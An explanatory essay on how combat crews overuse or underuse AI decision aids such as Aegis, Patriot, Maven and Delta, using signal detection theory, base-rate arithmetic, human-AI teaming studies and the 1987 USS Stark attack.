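# Underuse and Overuse of AI Decision Aids in Combat

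## Decision aids in combat and the two ways of misusing them

A decision aid, or decision-support system, is software that gives a person an identification, a warning, a target proposal or a recommended action, which the person can accept or reject. Armed forces use them to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, to find targets and to compare courses of action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on complex decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data.

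Air defence shows the difficulty with these aids most plainly. A display labels an approaching radar track "hostile", and the crew has perhaps a minute to fire or hold. The crew cannot tell from the label alone whether it is correct. Firing on a wrong label may bring down an airliner or a friendly jet, while holding fire on a correct one, perhaps because the last few alarms were false, lets the missile reach the crew's position.

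### What the software does

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little, define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". In combat, this includes five stages: detecting, identifying, ranking, recommending and acting. Detecting means picking out an object in radar returns or drone video, and identifying means labeling it, for example as friend, unknown or hostile. Ranking puts the threats or targets in order, recommending pairs one of them with a response, and acting carries out the response. Errors at one stage carry into later ones, so a ranking of misidentified aircraft can get people killed even if the ranking step itself works correctly.

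Six systems come up often in the debate. Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard system for tracking aircraft and missiles by radar and guiding interceptors to them. Patriot does much the same job for the US Army from the ground. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, merges satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports and marks possible targets. It also proposes a weapon for each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is Israeli software that combines intelligence and points analysts towards objects that may be linked to armed groups. Lavender, also Israeli, deals with people. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, described it as a targeting system that had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects, whereas the Israeli military describes it as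 a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Ukraine's Delta gathers drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on a shared map, helps to find targets and passes them to drone units.

Delta also shows how the stages divide between software and people. *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, describes live video in which a green box marks Russian equipment, a blue box marks Ukrainian forces, and an orange box marks a case where the two are hard to tell apart. A duty officer then types in a target's coordinates, and a marker appears on every nearby unit's map.

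These systems have moved past trials. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, a period that included the war against Iran. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* that Germany is about to become the first NATO country to use Delta.

### Who has to act for a shot to happen

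Aegis and Patriot let a crew choose how much to leave to the software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, find the two systems' modes closely comparable. With manual identification, an operator judges each track from its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an electronic query called Identification Friend or Foe. With automatic identification, the software makes that judgement from the same evidence. Two further modes govern firing. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats but fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires on anything that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it.

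The choice between semi-automatic and automatic mode determines what happens when the crew does nothing. If the crew hesitates, the system fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode, where the crew may lose what it was defending. The mode does not show how much judgment the crew exercises. In some of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the false identification.

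The safeguard for targeting software is a procedure for human review and approval. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports Palantir's position that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets. According to GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the Israeli military says analysts must independently investigate suggestions from its Gospel software and get an authorised officer's approval. Both are interested parties, and their statements describe who must approve a target without showing how closely that person examines it. Time pressure arises here too, from the number of recommendations awaiting review. Tom's Hardware reports that the director of a US intelligence agency put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.

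### Why the software is the wrong thing to study alone

A human-machine team consists of people and software that share a task, each doing part of the sensing, judging or acting. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, list related terms, from "human-machine interaction" to "human-autonomy teaming", which differ in how closely people and machines work together and how independent the machine is. Those distinctions matter little here. The larger socio-technical system matters more, because performance depends on all of it: the machine, its users, their training, their procedures and the organisation that sets these.

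The US Army and Navy provide the best argument for assessing the people and procedures around a decision aid as well as its software. Their air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, work in very similar ways, yet Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that the services ran them on nearly opposite principles. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics faulted the training for teaching rote drills at the expense of judgement. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify a single track and taught them that parts of Aegis could fail. A test of the software alone would have missed most of these differences.

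Medicine offers a clearer example, because there the software had passed its test. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Developers discovered only in the field that the clinics' surroundings and routines were the cause. Adding a person to a good program does not guarantee a better result either. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

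The National Academies also stress resilience, which they treat as a group's capacity to respond to change and disruption and still succeed. A crew with a decision aid is resilient if it continues to perform acceptably, and recovers, when the aid, the situation or the enemy changes.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). "Use" is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it or to make bad decisions. "Disuse" is neglect or underuse of automation. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so the operator is left with whatever tasks were not automated.

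People can misuse decision aids without bad intent, by overusing or underusing them. Overuse means following an aid, or leaving it unchecked, when its output does not warrant it. Underuse means ignoring, rejecting or switching off an aid when following it would give better results. Lee and See give a civilian example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Institutions can also underuse an aid. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, the Ukrainian army largely resisted Delta for years and kept using paper maps and radios.

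Abuse deserves more attention than it usually gets, since Parasuraman and Riley hold that it can promote both of the other failures. For example, they trace much disuse to false alarms, and trace those to alarm settings that ignore the base rate, the share of all cases that are real threats. The probability that a particular alarm is true, its predictive value, depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, so where real threats are rare, even a good detector can give mostly false alarms. An operator who learns to ignore such alarms is responding to a choice of settings that someone else made long before.

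### Trust, reliance and two kinds of overuse

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is how the person then behaves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, similarly distinguishes accepting vulnerability from acting on advice.

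Trust and reliance often don't match. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to use it, or distrust it but follow it because there is no other information. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. So a survey in which soldiers say they trust a system is weak evidence of what they will do with it. However, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, which limits how well the review's findings apply to the military.

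Overuse often stems from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a crew fires on a friendly jet because the display labels it an enemy. These errors typically begin with a false positive, an alarm or target proposal where there is no real threat or target. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the aid did not report a real threat (a miss), as when a drone gets through while the screen stays clear. Errors of omission are probably harder to guard against, since the operator has no alert to question.

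Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is at least as good as the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal, which helps to explain why aversion gets less attention than automation bias. They also argue that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but that the absence of that bias does not imply aversion. This seems right for one function at one moment, but it is less clear for a whole system, because people can trust some parts of it and not others, which Lee and See call functional specificity. For example, a crew might rely too heavily on a system's identifications and ignore its ranking of threats.

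### Four outcomes

Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the crew follows or rejects it. Mishra and colleagues describe the four combinations with terms from earlier research. The examples below assume that the display labels a track "hostile".

| | Crew follows the advice | Crew rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct adherence: the crew fires on a real missile | Detrimental override (underuse): the crew holds fire and the missile hits |
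| **Advice is wrong** | Detrimental adherence (overuse): the crew fires on a friendly jet | Corrective override: the crew holds fire and the jet flies on |

When an aid labels a contact "hostile", underuse can lose a battle and overuse can kill the wrong people. These consequences swap when the label is "civilian". A crew that follows a wrong "civilian" label lets an attacker through, and a crew that overrides a correct one may kill a planeload of passengers, as the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* did in 1988. Errors of omission also fit the table if the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is there.

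The table leaves out what the crew had decided before seeing the aid's advice. Raees and Papangelis include this in a longer version with eight rows. Without it, correct adherence covers both the operator whom the aid saved from a mistake and the operator who would have been right anyway. Experimenters can ask for a first judgement before they show the advice, but a crew under attack has little chance to record one.

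The cells also need separate counts, because a change that raises the count in a good cell can also raise it in a bad one. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that drew on photographs and specifications. When the display showed that the two sources agreed, participants followed the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Agreement was uninformative, because the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. Pricing used cars is very different from responding to incoming missiles, but the same arithmetic applies. A display that only makes a crew more compliant increases both correct and detrimental adherence.

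Calibrated use means following the aid when its output is better than the alternative, given the harm that errors and delay would cause, and checking or rejecting it otherwise. This is a policy over many cases, so a crew can use an aid well and still sometimes shoot at the wrong aircraft.

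## When an operator should follow the aid: error rates, base rates and costs

Whether an operator should follow an aid depends on how often the aid errs, how common real threats are and how much harm each kind of error does. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals, combines these factors into a rule for deciding when to act. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies the theory to any repeated yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a scan shows cancer or whether a plane intends to attack a ship.

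### Evidence and the alarm threshold

The theory treats all the evidence about a case as a single number. For a radar track, this could be a score from 0 to 100 that combines speed, height, course and electronic emissions. Hostile tracks tend to score higher than other tracks, but the scores overlap. If a missile and an airliner descending towards a ship both score 60, no software setting can separate them.

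Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score at which the aid raises an alarm. If it is lowered from 70 to 50, the aid also flags every track that scores between 50 and 70, so it misses fewer hostile tracks but raises more false alarms on harmless ones. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for mammograms. Radiologists who act on a 5% probability of cancer might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and raise false alarms for 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If they act on a 2% probability, they might catch 95 cancers and raise 50 false alarms.

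Reducing both errors requires better evidence, such as another sensor that separates the scores of hostile and harmless tracks more widely. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and people who set their own thresholds choose very different ones. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal samples to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Of the 121 technicians who used ultrasound, some reported no cracks in the uncracked samples, while others reported cracks in nearly all of them.

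The threshold also affects how much time people have to respond. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes this trade-off for collision warnings in cars. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to brake but is more likely to be unnecessary. Air-defence crews face a similar choice, because the evidence about a track usually improves as it approaches, but the crew has less time left to respond.

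### How much an alarm is worth

Suppose an aid catches 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of every 1,000 tracks, 10 are hostile on a quiet day and 200 are hostile in a raid.

| Per 1,000 tracks | Quiet day | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 10 | 200 |
| Other tracks | 990 | 800 |
| True alarms (95% of hostile tracks) | 9.5 | 190 |
| False alarms (2% of other tracks) | 19.8 | 16 |
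| Share of alarms that are true | 32% | 92% |
| Share of unflagged tracks that are hostile | 0.05% | 1.3% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the predictive value of an alarm for any base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-positive rate *f*:

P(hostile, given an alarm) = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

For the quiet day, this is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or 32%. Equivalently, an alarm multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by *h*/*f*, which is 47.5 for this aid. On the quiet day it turns odds of 1 to 99 into roughly 1 to 2, and in the raid it turns odds of 1 to 4 into roughly 12 to 1. The alarm is equally strong evidence on both days, but the results differ because a track in the raid is more likely to be hostile before the alarm sounds.

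Overall accuracy does not show this. The aid classifies 98% of the quiet day's tracks correctly, but a broken aid that never raised an alarm would classify 99% correctly.

Rare threats produce the same problem outside the armed forces. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, concluded that because collisions are rare, only a small proportion of a car's collision alarms would be true, even if the system were sensitive and had a low false-alarm rate. Swets and colleagues cite a worse case, a luggage scanner that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered in the 1980s. It would have caught 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flagged 5% of other bags, producing an estimated 5 million false alarms for each real bomb. They add that buyers of cockpit warning systems still commonly specified a high detection rate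 without mentioning false alarms. An air force that buys a targeting aid that way has little idea what proportion of its alarms will be true.

### When the probability is high enough to fire

Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, given everything the crew knows. If the crew holds fire, it risks a miss with probability *p*. If it engages, it risks a false engagement with probability 1 − *p*. Counting correct decisions as free of cost, engaging does less expected harm when

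(1 − *p*) × C(false engagement) < *p* × C(miss)

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false engagement) / [C(false engagement) + C(miss)]

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the crew should fire on the aid's alarms in the raid (92%) and hold fire on the quiet day (32%).

The threshold changes greatly when one error would kill many more people than the other. Suppose a miss would sink a ship with 300 sailors, and a false engagement would bring down a friendly fighter with two people aboard. Counting only lives, the threshold is 2/302, or 0.7%, and the crew should fire on an alarm on either day. Now suppose the missile would kill 30 sailors, and a false engagement would destroy an airliner with 300 people aboard. The threshold rises to 300/330, or 91%. The probability that an alarm is correct is far below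 that on the quiet day and only just above it in the raid.

By the fighter example's 0.7% threshold, the crew in the raid should fire at every track on the screen, because even among the tracks that the aid did not flag, 1.3% are hostile. Few commanders would accept that, which suggests that a count of lives omits much of what they care about. An aid's label can change a decision only if the threshold lies between the probability that an unflagged track is hostile and the probability that a flagged one is, here 1.3% and 92%.

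Designers can use the same reasoning to set the alarm's threshold. In the formula that Swets and colleagues give, the best threshold is the odds against a threat multiplied by the ratio of costs. No fixed threshold suits both the quiet day and the raid, because with equal costs the evidence should favour "hostile" by 99 to 1 before the alarm sounds on the quiet day, but by only 4 to 1 in the raid.

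Commanders may be reluctant to put numbers on these costs, but any firing policy implies a ratio between them. A crew that fires on every alarm on the quiet day acts as if a miss were at least twice as bad as a false engagement.

### When a second look pays

Crews often have a third option: they can wait and check by calling the aircraft on the radio, comparing its track with airline schedules or asking another unit what its sensors show. The check is worth making when it prevents more harm than the delay causes. It can prevent harm only if a possible result would change what the crew does.

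Suppose that a check confirms 90% of hostile tracks and wrongly confirms 10% of the others, and that missing a hostile track is as bad as wrongly engaging another track. On the quiet day, a crew that cannot check should hold fire on all 29 or so alarms, which means 9.5 misses. If it checks each one and fires only on confirmed threats, it misses about 1 hostile track and wrongly engages about 2 others, for about 3 errors in all. Checking is better unless the delay would let through more than about 77% of the threats it confirms, because without the check the crew would not have fired at all.

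In the raid, the same check increases total errors. Firing on all 206 alarms causes 16 false engagements. Firing only on confirmed alarms causes fewer than 2 but lets 19 real attackers through, which raises the total to almost 21 errors. Of the alarms that the check rejects, 57% are still true, which is above the 50% threshold. The crew gains nothing by waiting for the check because it should fire whatever the result.

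The answer changes again if an airliner may be in the area and the threshold for firing is 91%. If the check rejects the alarm, the probability of a missile is 57%, so the operator should now hold fire. The check is therefore worth making unless the delay would let through about 73% of the confirmed missiles. A general order to verify every alarm, or to verify none, will be wrong in some of these situations.

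Considerable doubt can also remain after a second test confirms a positive result. Swets and colleagues describe HIV testing among company employees, about 0.3% of whom had the virus. Using 1991 estimates for the best screening and confirmatory tests, they report that a person who tested positive on both had only a 13% probability of being infected.

### When a person and an aid together beat either alone

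The check in this example works because it makes different mistakes from the aid. An operator who only looks again at the same radar data will tend to misjudge the same tracks. If the operator wrongly confirms 80% of the aid's false alarms instead of 10%, a confirmed alarm on the quiet day is true 35% of the time, barely above the 32% before the check. Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested this in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* with people who watched for faults alongside an automatic alarm. The more the person's information depended on the alarm's, the worse the person and alarm together distinguished faults from normal states.

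People and software tend to make different mistakes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and several image-recognition programs classify 4,800 images, many blurred by noise. They then combined the answers in pairs, taking account of each member's confidence. The correlation between a person's judgements and a program's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. Mixed pairs were generally more accurate than pairs of people or pairs of programs, but pairing a person with a weak program did not always beat pairing two people.

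However, that study used a statistical model to do the combining. In combat, the operator usually has to do it by judging when the aid is right. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier evidence that people adjust too little to the aid. After an alarm, they correctly demand less evidence before reporting a threat, but they don't lower their threshold as far as they should.

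The largest review of the earlier experiments suggests that this is a serious loss. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. As mentioned earlier, it found that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It was 0.27 in tasks that required a choice between fixed options, such as identifying a track. However, the combination did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

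The combination's performance depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but their review did not test it directly.

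The people who judged hotel reviews would have done better by always agreeing with the AI. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why a human should be involved at all in such cases, legal and ethical reasons aside. Raees and Papangelis, by contrast, do not count blanket agreement as appropriate reliance, even with an accurate system, because the person is not telling good advice from bad. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad does least harm by following whichever source makes the less serious errors, but that operator is not a safeguard, and it would be misleading to call the arrangement one.

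Later work has qualified the 2024 result without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, gave participants no practice, and never told them whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Human–AI combinations performed 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when there was no feedback and 0.12 better when there was, though neither figure clearly differed from zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences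 between the studies might explain the gap. If feedback does matter, crews are badly placed to benefit, because they may never learn what a track really was.

The most recent synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the 2024 review. As in that review, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35, or 0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded. The estimates of this shortfall come from the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, not the rule-based aids and simple classifiers that more closely resemble an automatic track identifier, so the 2024 review is probably the better guide for air defence.

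The right comparison depends on what the armed force could do instead. If law or policy requires a person to decide, the alternative is a person without the aid, and the average aid improves on that considerably. If the force could let the system fire automatically, the finding that a person and an aid together were less accurate than the better of the two alone is an argument for automatic fire, at least where the aid is more accurate than the person. But most of these experiments did not involve weapons, and an accuracy score counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad.

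A person adds most by knowing something that the aid does not. Swets and colleagues retell a story by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a statistical rule gives an 84% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tomorrow, but a clinician knows that the professor has just broken a leg. Weather forecasting supports this point, as local forecasters who adjusted a computer's predictions of temperature and rain consistently improved them. But the developers of one statistical tool for predicting violence by psychiatric patients first thought that clinicians' adjustments might help and later concluded that they did harm. A radio reply from a pilot is a good reason to overrule a "hostile" label, and a much stronger one than a vague sense that the track looks harmless.

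Designers should also consider the operator when they set an alarm's threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an automatic alarm and the person who checks it as one system. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they found that the two together may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. A threshold that performs best when the software is tested alone may therefore be too low when a busy operator has to deal with every alarm.

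### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumes that the aid's error rates are known. Suppose testers estimated the 2% false-positive rate from 100 harmless tracks, two of which set off the alarm. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the share of alarms that are true on the quiet day could range from about 80% down to 12%. Combat records may not give a better estimate. Swets and colleagues warn that testers should not use a system's own output to decide the correct answers they score it against. A unit makes this mistake if it logs a destroyed aircraft as hostile because the aid labelled it hostile, and it then counts every wrongful engagement as a success.

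For some recommendations, such as which of two plans to adopt, there may never be a right answer to check against. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose checking whether a language model keeps its recommendation when asked the question again, in different words, with more detail or about a related situation. An operator has little reason to follow a model that reverses its recommendation when the options change order. But a model can be consistently wrong, so stability cannot replace the error rates in the formula.

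Jamming, bad weather or a new type of drone can change the aid's error rates, and the base rate can jump within minutes. The number of alarms is a clue to the base rate, since the example aid produces about 29 per 1,000 tracks on the quiet day and 206 in the raid, but the first missiles of a raid arrive while the count still looks normal. Human judgment may not make up for the aid's weaknesses in unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks in which people working with an AI did no better on unfamiliar cases than the AI alone.

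Signal detection theory also treats threats as random, but an enemy can study the aid and adapt to it. If the attackers in the raid add 200 decoys that the aid flags as readily as real missiles, the share of alarms that are true falls from 92% to 48%. If the attackers learn to fly like civilian aircraft and the aid catches only half of them, the share of unflagged tracks that are hostile rises from 1.3% to 11%. The crew may not know that the figures measured before the enemy adapted are out of date.

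Finally, the cost rule is applied to each track separately, so it can miss later consequences. An interceptor fired at a decoy may kill no one but leave the ship without one an hour later. The rule also requires the harm from both errors to be measured on one scale, and there is no agreed way to weigh sailors' lives against those of airline passengers. However the lives are weighed, the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

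## What underuse costs: time, workload and missed threats

A crew that ignores or switches off its aid has to do the aid's work itself. Operators must search the radar picture for new tracks, match each track with reports from other sensors and judge whether it is hostile. The same few people do all of this, so they can't assess every track as soon as it appears.

Suppose one operator needs 40 seconds to identify a track by hand, and a new track appears every 30 seconds. After ten minutes, 20 tracks have appeared and the operator has dealt with 15. The next track will wait 200 seconds before anyone looks at it. With an aid that cuts the work to 20 seconds a track, no queue forms. Without the aid, the operator could shorten the queue by skipping steps, or by concentrating on a few tracks instead of scanning for others, but may then miss a threat. People short of time also tend to stick to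 one way of working even when it works badly.

The harm in ignoring an aid depends on how many threats it finds that the crew would miss. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) gives the example of software that looks for improvised bombs. Developers can most easily train it to find badly hidden ones, which soldiers tend to spot for themselves. Suppose one program finds 90 of 100 bombs, but soldiers would have found 85 of those 90 without it. If they ignore the program, they miss five bombs that it would have found. Another program finds only 30 of the 100, but soldiers would have missed 25 of those. Ignoring the second program therefore leads them to miss five times as many bombs, even though its hit rate is much lower.

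### Ninety seconds

A missile that a ship detects at 27 km, flying at 300 metres per second, arrives in 90 seconds. The crew cannot spend all that time deciding. Assume the ship must destroy the missile at least 3 km away, an interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly that far, and the crew needs 10 seconds to assign a weapon and launch it.

| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The missile appears on radar at 27 km |
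| 65 | Last moment to decide to fire |
| 75 | The interceptor launches |
| 80 | The interceptor meets the missile at 3 km |
| 90 | The missile would hit the ship |

If each check takes 15 seconds, the crew has time for four. If it wants to keep 20 seconds in reserve for a second shot, it has to decide by 45 seconds and has time for three. If the crew also has no working alert and nobody notices the track for 25 seconds, it has time for only one check while keeping that reserve. After a delay of 35 seconds, it has time for none.

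Underuse can therefore cause wrongful shots as well as late ones. A crew that notices a track late has to choose between firing on little evidence and not firing at all. A radio call or a look at the airline schedule might have saved an airliner, but only if the crew had 15 seconds for it. Several tracks at once also leave less time for each. One operator who gives each track a single check can deal with four by the 65-second mark, and a fifth missile goes unexamined.

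### USS *Stark*

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's official investigation, available in redacted form (U.S. Navy, 2018), found that the ship never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

The crew had far longer than 90 seconds. According to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, an American radar plane warned *Stark* of the Mirage more than an hour before the attack. The destroyer *Coontz* then passed on the Mirage's position every few minutes and described it as flying a ship-attack profile. *Stark*'s own radar picked it up at 20:58, 70 miles away and eleven minutes before the first missile hit, but only after the captain asked from the bridge why there was no radar picture of it.

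| System | Condition | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| Track from the radar plane | Working | Followed it, but expected the aircraft to fly past |
| Automatic tracker for the air-search radar | Broken | Kept the track without it; had filed no fault report |
| Receiver that detects enemy radars and missiles | Switched on; may have failed to recognise the Exocets | Had turned off the sound of its missile alarm |
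| Main fire-control radar | Working, in search mode | Locked on to the aircraft seconds before the first hit |
| Second fire-control radar | Working, on standby | Never tracked the aircraft or the missiles with it |
| Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down missiles | On standby, with a known wiring fault | Left it on standby |
| Launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar | Unarmed | Armed them in the last minute or so, but did not fire |

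At 21:03 a radar operator asked to send the pilot a standard warning, and the tactical action officer, who was running the watch, said to wait. Two minutes later the Mirage, 32.5 nautical miles away, turned towards the ship. Nobody noticed until about 21:07, when the officer saw the change of course. The first missile left the aircraft in that same minute.

The crew then had to do several things at once. The officer had someone call the captain, who was neither in his cabin nor on the bridge, and ordered radio warnings to the pilot. An ensign went to start the weapons console, but first had to ask the ship's second-in-command to leave the chair. The technician who operated Phalanx and the second fire-control radar had gone to the toilet at 20:50, and a sailor was looking for him. A lookout's call of "missile inbound" reached a telephone talker in the same room as the officer, but nobody told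 the officer. The first missile hit at 21:09, and the second hit within about 30 seconds.

Only some of this was underuse. The broken tracker was an equipment failure, made worse because nobody had reported it. The crew could have used the muted alarm, the idle radar, the gun on standby and the unarmed chaff launchers, but did not. The crew gave reasons for two of these choices. The receiver's operator said that the alarm went off too easily and was distracting. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports that the captain, Glenn Brindel, said Phalanx normally stayed in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Patriot units later lost their authority to engage because of fear of the same error, after the friendly-fire incidents of 2003.

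The base rate also made the crew's calm understandable. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. This record gave the crew good reason not to shoot at the Mirage early, but little reason not to arm the chaff launchers, which took about 45 seconds, or ask the pilot to identify himself, since neither step could have hurt anyone. When a Mirage came within 39 miles of *Coontz* three days earlier, that ship's crew called the pilot, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, though the aircraft never turned towards them.

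It is less certain that better use of the equipment would have saved *Stark*. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp concluded the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. Brindel replied that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", according to the newspaper's *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Some evidence supports him. Neither of the receiver's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen, so the muted sound may have made no difference. Unnamed officials said in the newspaper's *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* that Phalanx should have raised an alarm even in manual mode. The missiles also came in near the edge of the gun's blind zone.

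The U.S. Naval Institute account suggests that chaff launched very late might still have worked, because the second missile caused the casualties. But the official investigation found that the first missile did more damage because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship, even though its warhead failed to explode. The crew would probably have had to stop both missiles to prevent most of the harm.

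The *Stark* case is also weak evidence that overload causes missed threats. The watch had little to do until the last two minutes, and several members were preparing to write a routine report on the aircraft's passage. They already had the time that an aid is supposed to save but did not use it.

### Measuring the gains

Researchers can measure workload by asking people to rate it, often with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. They can also add a second task, such as answering radio calls, and see how much performance on it suffers, or they can record heart rate or pupil size. Workload can drop because an aid takes over tedious work or because the operator stops checking the aid, so a drop counts as a gain only if accuracy holds up.

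Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) varied the reliability of an automated aid in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*. With reliable automation, controllers detected conflicts between aircraft sooner and better than they did manually. Their performance fell significantly with imperfect automation, with a marginal trend towards a larger drop when the aid tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms. Like air-defence crews, controllers monitor many aircraft under time pressure, though nobody is trying to deceive them. How much users lose by switching off an aid therefore depends on its reliability, and they may lose little if it is poor.

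The US Air Force has reported larger gains from a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After watching military staff solve planning problems, software developers build tools in about two weeks and then test them. The Air Force said the tools in the first experiment in 2025 made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

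In the second, staff and software matched weapons to given targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff working by hand produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is roughly 400 times as many plans per minute. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software matched people's accuracy, and mentions one case in which 70% of recommendations were valid and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said the plans were not necessarily viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

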